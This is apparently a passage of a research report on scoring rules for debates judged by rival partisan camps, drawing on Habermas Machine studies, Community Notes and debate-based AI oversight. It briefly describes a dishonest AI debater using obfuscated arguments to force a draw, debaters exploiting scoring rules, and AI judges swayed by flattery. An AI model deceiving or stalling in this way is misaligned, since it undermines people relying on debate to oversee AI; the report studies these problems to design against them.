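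To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as a mediator and promised that person a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and the test did not include the critique stage. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

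Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or on whether they included the minority's view. So some of the AI's advantage probably came from good writing rather than better treatment of dissenters.

The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might favour whatever they had just worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. The groups ranked revisions that drew on those critiques above statements from a version of the system that was not given the critiques.

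### The text moved one way and opinions the other

Participants rated their position on the underlying question, such as whether taxes are too high, before and after the sessions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by subtracting the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, human mediators' statements that had beaten the AI's produced a similar convergence, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

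Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In groups that were divided at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Yet the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. The researchers converted the opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and estimated how much each side had contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their estimated weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

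A minority can gain influence over the wording of a group statement while losing members to the other side. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people shifted because they had seen more statements favouring the majority, and concluded that the content of the statements was responsible. The content may have given people good reasons to shift, or people may have felt pressure from reading a text presented as the whole group's view. The difference matters in a debate because a debater who appeals to identity also persuades people by telling them what their group believes.

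The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who considered nine questions over three weekly sessions. Groups again converged. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit, which Tessler and colleagues had expected to be more entrenched, did not change. The method may therefore have little effect on entrenched questions, where people most want a cross-camp rule.

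### A majority rule for finding common ground

The Schulze method would choose the high tax from the three carbon tax statements because the three Greens, a majority of the group of five, all prefer it to both alternatives. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a rule so favourable to majorities is a poor way to find common ground. They accept that minorities had some influence on average in the DeepMind experiments, but point out that this guarantees nothing to any particular group.

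They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea from the 1980s that gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40 percent of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 60 percent of the alternatives to it. The two Rurals are such a coalition, and they can block the high tax because they prefer both the rebate and further study, which are 67 percent of the alternatives. The Greens, with 60 percent of the people, need to prefer more than 40 percent of the alternatives, so they can block further study because they prefer both the high tax and the rebate. No coalition can block the rebate, so it is the only alternative in the core.

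One of Chooi and colleagues' examples comes close to an identity appeal. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method picks the insult however many neutral versions there are, because it is designed so that adding near-duplicates doesn't change the result. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority can block the insult. The rule also protects every possible coalition, so nobody has to define the camps in advance. However, blocking power depends on the pool of drafts, so the minority could no longer block the insults if the model wrote mostly insults.

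Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. Statements that a language model wrote specifically as common ground usually did well, but they did worse when the model had not been properly tuned to the population.

For designers who know only how people rank the options, *Optimal Voting* (2026) supports a simpler rule, which is to choose the option that the fewest people rank last. With many voters, this rule comes closer to max-min on average than any other rule that awards points by rank. With only five voters, the two can differ. Nobody ranks the rebate last, so it would win under this rule, whereas further study won under max-min.

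### Is agreement the right goal?

In May 2025 Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg published a letter in *Science* about how perceived objectivity affected participants' judgments of the Habermas Machine. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. If so, participants were partly endorsing a machine that seemed neutral rather than the text itself. Researchers could check this by swapping the labels on human and AI statements. The same concern applies to any cross-camp verdict that judges accept because a formula produced it.

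Other critics doubt that the procedure counts as deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who never meet cannot build trust or empathy, and that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect their opponents. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that the results cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the system just found a framing everyone could accept.

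Tessler and colleagues already address some of these points in the *Science* paper. They concede that private mediation may lose the personal relationships that people form when they meet. They also say that a statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it without sharing all of them because they think the process was fair. This reasonably answers the charge that the system hides disagreement, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret, since people who choose "agree" could mean that a statement is right or only that it is fair. The shift in people's own positions is better evidence that the effect involved more than clever wording, because participants rated those positions separately from the statements.

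*Beyond Moderation* describes a later experiment that brought back conversation. Groups on an online platform voted on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of discussion, and the AI suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. This is encouraging for debate because such people would be the hardest judges to persuade.

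Generative social choice, a related line of research, often drops the requirement that everyone share one text. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process that condensed the written opinions of 100 people into five statements. The process guarantees proportional representation, which means roughly that if a fifth of the participants would all support some statement, the final five must take their views into account. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel, presents a working version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and warns that the model's answers can be biased, invented or sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the mathematical guarantee depends on the quality of those answers. A set of five statements can represent both the Greens and the Rurals without either camp having to accept anything the other says, which is useful for a consultation but cannot settle a debate.

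### One writer and no opponent

If the Rurals object to the high tax, a consensus writer can add a rebate or suggest a lower rate. A debater who has to defend the tax can only change the reasons it gives. The writer won unanimous support in 40.8 percent of divided rounds, but it did so partly by changing the position, so that figure is a poor guide to how often a debater could win both camps.

The AI that writes the statement also has nobody to contradict it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, and that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If the whole group shared a mistake, a statement repeating it could win unanimous approval, and nobody in the process would gain from correcting it, as one side usually would in a debate.

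Opposing camps can also endorse the same statement more easily than they can agree on a verdict. Greens and Rurals can both give a statement 5 out of 7 and still disagree about whether to adopt the tax. When judges must choose a winner, every vote for one debater is a vote the other loses, and both debaters are trying to win over the same camps.

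## How would the rule be written for two opposing debaters?

Formulas designed for notes and consensus statements behave differently when two debaters compete for the same votes. With two camps and a forced choice, max-min scoring picks the same winner as giving each camp equal weight, so it does no more to stop a debater from trading one camp's votes for the other's. For a cross-camp rule to do more, organisers have to let some debates end without a winner or ask judges for something other than a choice between the two debaters.

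### Five ways to score the same votes

Let p₁ be the share of camp 1 that votes for debater A, and p₂ the share of camp 2. Everyone else votes for B, so B's shares are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. Camp 1 has n₁ judges, of whom v₁ vote for A, and camp 2 has n₂ judges, of whom v₂ vote for A.

| Rule | Debater A's score |
|---|---|
| Pooled | (v₁ + v₂) / (n₁ + n₂) |
| Equal-weight | (p₁ + p₂) / 2 |
| Max-min | min(p₁, p₂), the smaller of the two shares |
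| Product | p₁ × p₂ |
| Group-informed consensus | (v₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) × (v₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2) |

B's score comes from the same formulas with B's votes.

Organisers of public consultations already use most of these. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a 2024 project with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers expected unequal numbers from the three groups and did not want to turn anyone away, so they calculated results within each group first. They then averaged the groups' rankings of the statements and used the lowest group's figure for agreement. Five joint demands to world leaders won at least 90 percent support in every group. However, all the participants were already peacebuilders, and nobody was arguing against the statements.

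Polis multiplies the groups' shares of agreement, after adding 1 to each group's count of agree votes and 2 to its total votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that these additions set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and smooth it when few people have. Because the formula multiplies the shares, one small group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low even if everyone else supports it.

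### Two camps and a forced vote

Researchers usually treat debate as a zero-sum game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, for example, give one debater a payoff V and the other −V. The natural choice for V here is A's score minus B's, which is A's margin. Under the equal-weight rule it is

(p₁ + p₂)/2 − [1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2] = p₁ + p₂ − 1

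Under max-min, B's weaker camp is the one that likes A more, so B's score is 1 minus the larger of p₁ and p₂. A's margin is

min(p₁, p₂) − [1 − max(p₁, p₂)] = p₁ + p₂ − 1

because the smaller and larger of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves. The product rule gives

p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

In any debate between two camps, all three rules give the same winner by the same margin. Group-informed consensus works the same way but uses its adjusted shares instead of the raw ones.

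Asking judges for their confidence does not help either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge picks a winner with between 50 and 100 percent confidence, and a debater's reward is the judge's expected confidence in that debater's side. Confidence in A and confidence in B still add up to 1, so averaging confidence within each camp leaves the algebra unchanged.

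The equivalence does not come from research on bridging, where there was little reason to consider it. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies pooled and max-min scoring to online comments. Users can approve of as many comments as they like, so support for one comment does not determine support for another. In a two-camp debate with forced votes, by contrast, each debater's weaker camp is the other's stronger one.

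The speeches from the carbon tax debate show the effect. Debater A argues for the tax:

| Speech for the tax | Greens for A | Rurals for A | A's weaker camp | B's weaker camp | A's max-min margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and rebate | 55% | 55% | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Insult | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| More effective insult | 95% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

When each speech was scored alone, the rebate speech got 55 and the first insult got 10. Subtracting B's score cuts that 45-point lead to 10 points, and the more effective insult now scores higher than both. Equal weighting is still better than pooling, which would have given the first insult a 16-point win.

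A debater in a close contest can benefit from an identity appeal in the same way. Suppose A has the support of 55 percent of the Greens and 45 percent of the Rurals, which is a tie under max-min. A then makes an appeal that raises its Green support to 75 percent and cuts its Rural support to 35 percent. A's support in its weaker camp has fallen by 10 points, but B's support in its own weaker camp, the Greens, has fallen by 20, from 45 percent to 25. A therefore wins by 35 to 25, a margin of 0.10.

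The geometric mean (the square root of the product) would always give the same winner as the product but would be a worse reward for training. A debater with 55 percent of both camps would get a margin of 0.10, while one with 95 percent of one camp and 15 percent of the other would get 0.17. Both average 55 percent support, but the debater who divided the judges would get the larger reward.

### A third camp

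With three camps, the rules can pick different winners. Suppose A wins 70 percent of one camp, 40 percent of another and 35 percent of the third, and B wins the rest. A averages 48.3 percent, so B wins under equal weighting. A wins under max-min because its lowest share is 35 percent and B's is 30. B also wins under the product rule, by 0.117 to 0.098.

This max-min verdict is hard to defend, because B has the higher average and a majority in two of the three camps. With any number of camps, the max-min margin under forced votes is A's highest share plus its lowest share, minus 1, so the camps in between have no effect. A third camp therefore breaks the equivalence but doesn't remove the incentive to divide the judges. For example, an identity appeal that raised A's share in its best camp from 70 to 80 percent and cut its share in its worst camp from 35 to 30 percent would double its margin,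 from 5 points to 10.

### Letting a debate end without a winner

The simplest remedy is a no-verdict option, under which nobody wins unless one debater persuades more than half of each camp. In the close contest above, A's identity appeal left it with 75 percent of the Greens and 35 percent of the Rurals, so A would not win. The appeal would also move A further from winning, because it increased A's shortfall among the Rurals from about 5 points to about 15.

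The Northern Ireland Assembly uses a test of this kind for some decisions. A proposal passes with a majority of all members voting, of the designated nationalists and of the designated unionists. It can also pass with 60 percent overall and at least 40 percent of each designation. In a debate, the second option would allow more verdicts when one camp strongly favors one debater. With camps of equal size, a debater could win with 80 percent of the Greens and 42 percent of the Rurals, but not with 75 and 35 percent.

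The main drawback is that a losing debater can try to force a stalemate. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a stalemate 0, and that A is about to win with 60 percent of the Greens and 55 percent of the Rurals. B then makes an identity appeal to the Rurals that offends the Greens. A's support falls to 45 percent among the Rurals and rises to 75 percent among the Greens. In a forced vote, the appeal would hurt B, because A's overall margin would rise from 15 points to 20. With a no-verdict option, it turns B's loss into a stalemate. The option stops identity appeals from winning debates but makes them useful for blocking a verdict.

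Debaters can also stall without mentioning politics. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of computation. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater break an argument into smaller claims and the other assign each claim a probability. The first debater loses if it cannot then show that one of the probabilities is wrong. An honest debater can therefore lose with a correct argument if small changes in those probabilities would overturn its conclusion.

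A political version of the rule could count a stalemate as a loss for whoever proposes a change. This would remove the proposer's reason to stall, but it would give the defender of the status quo a strong reason to do so. In Northern Ireland, a narrow majority of the Assembly backed same-sex marriage in 2015, on the fifth vote in three years, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it through the cross-community procedure. Same-sex marriage became legal there in January 2020, after the UK Parliament legislated for it.

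Organisers might instead penalise both debaters for a stalemate. If the penalty were as large as the one for losing, a debater who was behind would gain nothing by blocking. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, so two copies of the same model could get a higher combined score by letting one of them win than by arguing in earnest.

### Rating each debater separately

Judges could instead rate the debaters one at a time, for example by saying whether each made a good case. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of the two camps that approve of A, and b₁ and b₂ the shares that approve of B. A's max-min margin is then

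min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)

A judge may approve of both debaters or neither, so A's ratings no longer determine B's. Suppose 90 percent of Greens and 15 percent of Rurals approve of A's identity appeal, while 45 percent of Greens and 50 percent of Rurals approve of B's reply. A has the higher average, 52.5 percent to 47.5, but B wins under max-min by 45 to 15.

A Rural judge could think that A argued well and still oppose the tax. Ovadya and Thorburn describe YourView, an Australian site for discussing policy before the 2013 federal election. It gave participants a credibility rating based mainly on how much support their comments won from people who disagreed with them on the issue. A similar rule for debates could score each debater only by the ratings of judges who began on the other side.

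Separate ratings may also make AI judges harder to distract. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) found that AI judges were more easily swayed by assertive, wordy or flattering answers when comparing two answers than when scoring each alone. When comparing, they also tended not to call a tie between equally good answers. However, the judges were assessing whether an answer followed instructions, which is easier to settle than whether a tax is fair.

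Judges who hear only one side can be too generous. Before Arnesen and his co-authors trained their AI judge, it agreed with a lone adviser 72 percent of the time, although the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer in half the cases. When a judge read speeches for both answers together, it was nearly as accurate as in a full debate, even though the speakers never responded to each other. Judges should therefore read the whole exchange before they rate either debater.

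If partisan judges each approve of one debater and reject the other, B's ratings are again 1 minus A's, and the rule reduces to equal weighting. A also has a reason to attack B in front of the camp that already rates B lower, since B's score depends on that camp alone. Rewarding each debater only for its own ratings would remove this incentive, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, and both debaters could gain by attacking each other less.

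### Scoring how far each camp moves

In Oxford-style debates, the audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues analysed 108 such debates from the American series Intelligence Squared in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016). They chose the format because it separates the effect of the debate from what the audience already believed. During the discussion, winners took up more of the points their opponents had introduced, usually to challenge them. A scoring rule should encourage this habit, although the study found only a correlation and did not divide the audiences into camps.

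A cross-camp version would score each debater by its gain in the camp where it gained least. If judges must take a side both before and after the debate, this rule alone gives the same margin as weighting the two camps equally. When A gains d₁ in one camp and d₂ in the other, B gains −d₁ and −d₂. A's score is the smaller of d₁ and d₂, and B's is the negative of the larger, so A's margin is d₁ + d₂. The debater whose identity appeal gained 20 points among the Greens and lost 10 among the Rurals would still win by 10.

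If a debater must instead gain ground in every camp to win, the identity appeal fails, but debater A would win by moving the Greens from 60 to 65 percent and the Rurals from 20 to 35 percent. Requiring half of each camp would make that debate a stalemate, even though A persuaded people in both camps.

Letting judges answer "undecided" also helps, because both debaters can then gain in the same camp. Suppose A gains 25 points among the Greens and loses 5 among the Rurals, while B stays level among the Greens and gains 10 among the Rurals. A has the higher average gain, but B wins under max-min because its worst result is no change, while A's is a loss of 5 points.

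Collecting the first set of opinions is not difficult. Rahman and colleagues did it before their COVID-19 debates, and Carro and colleagues did it in their 2026 study. Both teams used the change in judges' opinions to measure whether debate helps, so the judges had little reason to misstate their initial opinions.

When the change in judges' positions decides the winner, judges have a reason to misreport where they started. A judge who supports A can claim at first to oppose it and then switch. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* discusses this problem at the Soho Forum, a debate series Epstein directs. Before one debate, the side arguing against the motion published a proposal to game the vote, and then won by 2.43 percentage points. Epstein found no evidence that the proposal affected the result, but labelled the result open to question. He treats any margin under 5 points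 as a dead heat, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

Epstein also thinks that dishonest voters on the two sides tend to cancel each other out. They may do so when all votes are pooled, but a cross-camp rule counts each camp separately. Suppose A honestly gains 5 points in each camp, but a tenth of the Greens, who support A, pretend at first to oppose it, and a tenth of the Rurals, who oppose A, pretend at first to support it. A's recorded support then rises 15 points among the Greens and falls 5 among the Rurals. If the camps are equal in size, the average gain is still 5 points, but A cannot win because it no longer gains in both camps. Asking for opinions on the general topic before announcing the exact question would make this tactic harder.

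Scoring change can also favor the side that starts with less support, because it has more people left to win over. An analysis of 119 debates published by Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared) found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. This pattern was much weaker on politics and economics, so it may matter less for political debates. But opinion also moved less on politics, with a median shift towards the winning side of 7.6 points, compared with 15.3 on science and technology. In a camp of fifty judges, 7.6 points is about four people, so chance could easily decide whether a debater gained ground in both camps.

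### Scoring one argument at a time

Judges could also rate each argument separately, as Polis participants do with comments. Each argument's score would be its approval in the camp that liked it less, and a debater's score would be the average across its arguments. Approving one argument does not lower the approval of any other, so the equivalence does not apply.

Scoring each argument separately also catches a debater who flatters each camp in turn. Suppose A makes one argument that 90 percent of Greens and 10 percent of Rurals approve of, and another that does the reverse. Each camp's average approval across the two arguments is 50 percent, so a max-min score based on those averages is 50. When the arguments are scored separately, each gets only 10, the approval from the camp that liked it less.

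In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) show how much a judge can learn from checking individual pieces of evidence. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical examples. The politician checks all eight, and anyone who submits a false example loses. Both economists can find four genuine examples, so doing that alone doesn't show which side is right. But if one economist has 32 to choose from and the other has 8, the first can far more easily meet an arbitrary extra condition.

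One rule in the paper favours the side with more evidence. It announces a random ranking of every set of examples the debaters could submit, and whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. An economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets of four, while an opponent with 8 can make only 70, so the economist would win about 99.8 percent of the time. Heckett and Conitzer's model always produces a winner, so judges can resist empty rhetoric without a no-verdict option if they count only evidence they can check. For a political debate, organisers could require both camps to accept each example as genuine. The method would suit a question like what happened to emissions after countries adopted a carbon tax, but it would not help decide who ought to pay, because having more examples does not make an arrangement fairer.

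Arguments that are acceptable one by one may also be inconsistent with each other. The safety case sketch warns that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and that judges who see only the separate parts may miss it. An advocate of the carbon tax might leave out the rebate when explaining how strongly the tax discourages driving, then subtract it when explaining how little the tax costs. Both camps could approve each statement without noticing the change. Cross-examination can expose it, but only if the judges also consider the arguments together.

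The rule also needs to set the number of arguments each side makes. Averaging their scores encourages a debater to make only its safest argument, while adding them up encourages padding. Heckett and Conitzer's example avoids both problems by requiring exactly four pieces of evidence from each side.

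## How should the rival groups of judges be defined?

Organisers can sort judges by declared party, by their prior beliefs about the subject, or by a position learned from their past ratings. The choice can change the verdict, because a debater who wins every camp under one sorting may lose a camp under another. Declared party is simple to collect and reflects the loyalties that identity appeals exploit, but judges can easily lie about it. Learned positions are harder to fake, but they require a long record of ratings, and the single scale that Community Notes uses leaves out an important kind of disagreement.

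### Declared party

Asking judges which party they support takes one survey question. Declared groups also work well where everyone already knows which division matters, as in the dialogues that Konya and colleagues ran with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Each side needed assurance that the other could not secretly tilt the result, and a fixed list of groups is easy to inspect.

Many people don't declare a side, though. In the Brazilian sample of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 12 percent declined to place themselves on a left-right scale, 16 percent said they did not think of themselves that way, and another 16 percent chose the centre. A party label is also a weak guide to someone's view on a particular question. For example, some Greens may oppose a carbon tax because they think it is too weak.

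Judges can also register in the wrong camp. Suppose a debater needs more than half of each camp to win. The evidence-based speech for the carbon tax won 33 of 60 Greens and 22 of 40 Rurals, but if six of its Rural opponents had registered as Green, the Green camp would have split 33 to 33 and the debate would have had no winner. Faking a win is much harder. The speech that insulted the Rurals won 54 Greens and only 4 Rurals, so 33 of its Green supporters would have had to register as Rural to give it a majority there. Organisers can make it harder to block or fake a win by assigning camps based on the party that judges gave a survey company months earlier for another purpose.

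### Belief about the subject

Rahman and colleagues had to screen 650 people to find 68 suitable judges for the mainstream and sceptical camps in their COVID-19 debates. They recorded beliefs about broad matters, such as where the virus came from and whether masks and vaccines work. The debates were about narrower claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones.

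That gap between the broad belief and the exact question is useful. If organisers sorted judges by their answer to the debated question, one camp would start out siding with debater A and the other with debater B. To win a majority in both camps, a debater would have to convert more than half of its opponents. In the COVID-19 debates, judges changed their answer in only 24 percent of sessions in the mainstream group and 28 percent among the sceptics. Judges who started out wrong but strongly confident switched to the right answer a third of the time. At those rates, requiring a majority in each camp would leave most debates undecided.

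Sorting judges by belief can also hide the effect of an identity appeal. A camp of carbon tax sceptics might contain Rurals who dislike the cost and Greens who want something stricter. An insult aimed at Rurals would lose the first group but might please the second, leaving the camp's overall support unchanged. Sorting by party therefore does more to discourage identity appeals, though sorting by belief suits an organiser who wants to know whether a debate corrects mistakes. Sorting by belief requires a new survey for each subject, and judges can misreport their beliefs as easily as their party.

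### Positions learned from ratings

Because Community Notes learns viewpoints from ratings alone, it can place people who reject every political label, but it needs a lot of data. Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct clusters of X raters on the main scale only among those with at least 50 ratings, because the algorithm pulls people with few ratings towards the middle. Rahman and colleagues' tasks took 11 minutes on average, and at that pace a judge would need more than nine hours to rate 50 debates. Rating single arguments would be faster, but it would work only if those arguments divided people in the same way as the debates.

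Someone must then choose the cutoffs between camps. In a comparison of AI-written and human-written notes, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) counts raters with a factor below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right, and those in between as neutral. A judge near either cutoff could change camps after a few more ratings.

A small minority of patient raters can game this system. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on artificial ratings. Some of their simulated raters rated poor notes honestly but marked down any note good enough to publish. X's filter for unreliable raters worked well while these saboteurs were rare. Once they made up about 12 percent of raters and did this consistently, the filter stopped catching them and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. When saboteurs targeted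 only notes with a particular leaning, between 5 and 20 percent of raters were enough to suppress those notes. On a panel of a hundred debate judges, 12 percent is only 12 people, although X's full system has further safeguards that might raise these figures.

Honest raters may also change how they rate if their standing depends on agreeing with the result. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a September 2022 rule change at Twitter that made the right to write notes depend on whether a person's ratings matched the final decisions. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Twitter changed owners in October 2022, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift. However, raters who joined before the rule change shifted differently from newcomers,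 which Alimohammadi and colleagues take as a sign that people were adapting to the rule. They propose weighting raters by how consistent their ratings are after the algorithm accounts for viewpoint, so that consistent dissenters keep their influence. Debate organisers could avoid the problem by never tying a judge's pay or future invitations to agreement with the verdict.

### A second axis of disagreement

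A single scale assumes that people who agree about politics will also tend to agree about which notes are helpful. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note two viewpoint factors instead of one in their refit of 212.9 million ratings from June 2026:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ₁ × fₙ₁ + fᵤ₂ × fₙ₂

The baseline, leniency and note intercept work as before. The extra product lets the model account for two raters who have the same politics but disagree for some other reason.

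Adding factors never worsens the fit to existing data, so the researchers hid 2 percent of the ratings and checked how well each version predicted them. They measured the root mean squared error, a typical gap between the predicted and actual rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The top row of the table comes from a smaller release of 55.7 million ratings because X replaced the earlier file before they could finish the comparison.

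| Ratings to predict | No axis | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ratings on all topics | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
| COVID notes left out when learning raters' positions | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | not tested |
| Ukraine notes left out when learning raters' positions | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | not tested |

The second axis cuts the prediction error by 6 percent, and a third barely reduces it further. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second axis no longer improved the predictions, so the gain comes from a real pattern in who agrees with whom.

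Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from the middle of the second axis. Notes about immigration divide raters most on the first axis but lie close to the middle of the second. The interpretation is reasonable but rests on how the topics rank on each axis. Nobody asked the raters whether they trusted health agencies or the news media, and some of the difference may be regional or linguistic.

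The lower rows of the table show a test of whether the second axis only records what a note is about. The researchers removed all COVID and Ukraine notes and learned the raters' positions from eight other topics. They then froze those positions, fitted the COVID and Ukraine notes to half of their ratings, and predicted the other half. For both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. People's ratings on unrelated topics therefore help predict how they will judge a COVID note, beyond what the main axis predicts. The test does not show that this second axis measures trust in institutions, because it was only weakly related to the second axis in the main fit.

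The second axis also helps to predict which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, and sorted them into fifths by their distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes in the nearest fifth and 11.7 percent of those in the furthest.

The researchers warn against concluding that X rejects these notes because its model has too few axes. The notes have low intercepts in both fits, so X would not publish them under the same rule even if it used two axes. Some may just be less helpful. The one-axis model does, however, fail to record that people at one end of the second axis supported them. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than X's current rule, and accepting agreement across either would be looser.

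Debate organisers who sort judges by party alone face the same problem. Suppose the debate is about closing schools in a pandemic, and 60 percent of Green judges and 60 percent of Rural judges trust the public health agencies. A debater who says little more than "the agencies recommend it" could win every judge who trusts the agencies and nobody else. The debater would then win 60 percent of the judges in each party without persuading anyone across the division that mattered, which was trust in the agencies. Sorting judges into four camps, one for each combination of party and trust, would reveal this.

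### The main divide differs between countries

Community Notes uses one scale for the whole world. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether it fits 13 countries. X does not reveal which accounts belong to which raters, so they studied the people whose posts had attracted notes. They inferred these people's politics from the members of parliament they followed, then checked how well those politics predicted which side of the scale the notes fell on. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

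| Country | Main divide among politicians' followers | Left against right | Attitude to elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Across the 13 countries, the main national divide scores 0.81 on average, so the learned scale usually captures the division that matters locally, which is not always left against right. In Argentina, attitudes to elites and institutions predict a note's side much better than left-right position does. An organiser who sorted Argentine judges into left and right could miss the rivalry that debaters would exploit.

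A scale shared across countries may also reflect another country's disputes. About 60 percent of people who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, but only 7 percent of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think this overlap explains why left and right fall at the same ends of the scale in every country they studied. Japanese judges' positions would be better estimated from Japanese disputes.

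The result also depends on the behaviour used to learn the scale. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) used retweets of politicians in nine countries and found that Germany's main divide was between establishment and populist parties. For Community Notes in Germany, however, a left-right divide was a slightly better predictor. In Poland, the two large rival parties are both on the right, so a right-wing camp would group their supporters together.

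In countries with many parties, organisers must either combine parties into blocs or treat each party as its own camp. Some parties, such as Emmanuel Macron's centrists in France, don't fit clearly into a bloc. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) ran its analysis three times, counting Macron as right-wing, as left-wing and not at all, and found similar results each time. Debate organisers could do the same and withhold any verdict that depends on where the centrists are placed.

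### Small camps, splinter groups and independents

Making every party a camp spreads the judges over more, smaller camps, so a debater with broad support is more likely to fall short in at least one of them by chance. Suppose a debater has the support of 60 percent of people in every camp and needs more than half of the judges in each. With a hundred judges, the debater would win about 81 percent of the time if they were split into two equal camps, 51 percent with four camps, and 1 percent with ten. Using two axes of disagreement therefore requires more judges as well as more camps.

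Konya and colleagues ranked statements by their lowest approval in any group. They defined groups by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side of the conflict, so low approval in a single subgroup could exclude a statement that both sides supported. Their system also estimated many of the votes, so the lowest approval figure might be wrong. They therefore also accepted statements that scored well under a Community Notes model, which estimates the main division in the votes.

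If small camps have a veto, factions have a reason to register as separate camps. In the carbon tax debate, 22 of 40 Rurals supported the evidence-based speech. If ten hardliners who opposed it had registered as a separate camp, the speech would have won 22 of the remaining 30 Rurals and none of the hardliners, and the debate would have had no winner. Weighting camps equally creates a similar incentive. A debater supported by 80 percent of Greens and 30 percent of Rurals averages 55 percent and wins, but if the Rurals split into two camps that vote the same way, the average falls to 47 percent and the debater loses.

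One defence is to set a minimum size for camps, as a share of the population rather than of the people who turn up. Groups below the minimum would join the nearest larger camp. Organisers could also require less support from small camps than from large ones. But size alone is a poor guide to how much say a group deserves. Konya and colleagues had good reason to give their groups equal influence despite unequal numbers, since common ground that left out one side would have been of little use. Farmers may be a small share of voters and still have a strong claim to be a camp in a debate about farm subsidies, much stronger than that of an equally small fringe party with no special stake.

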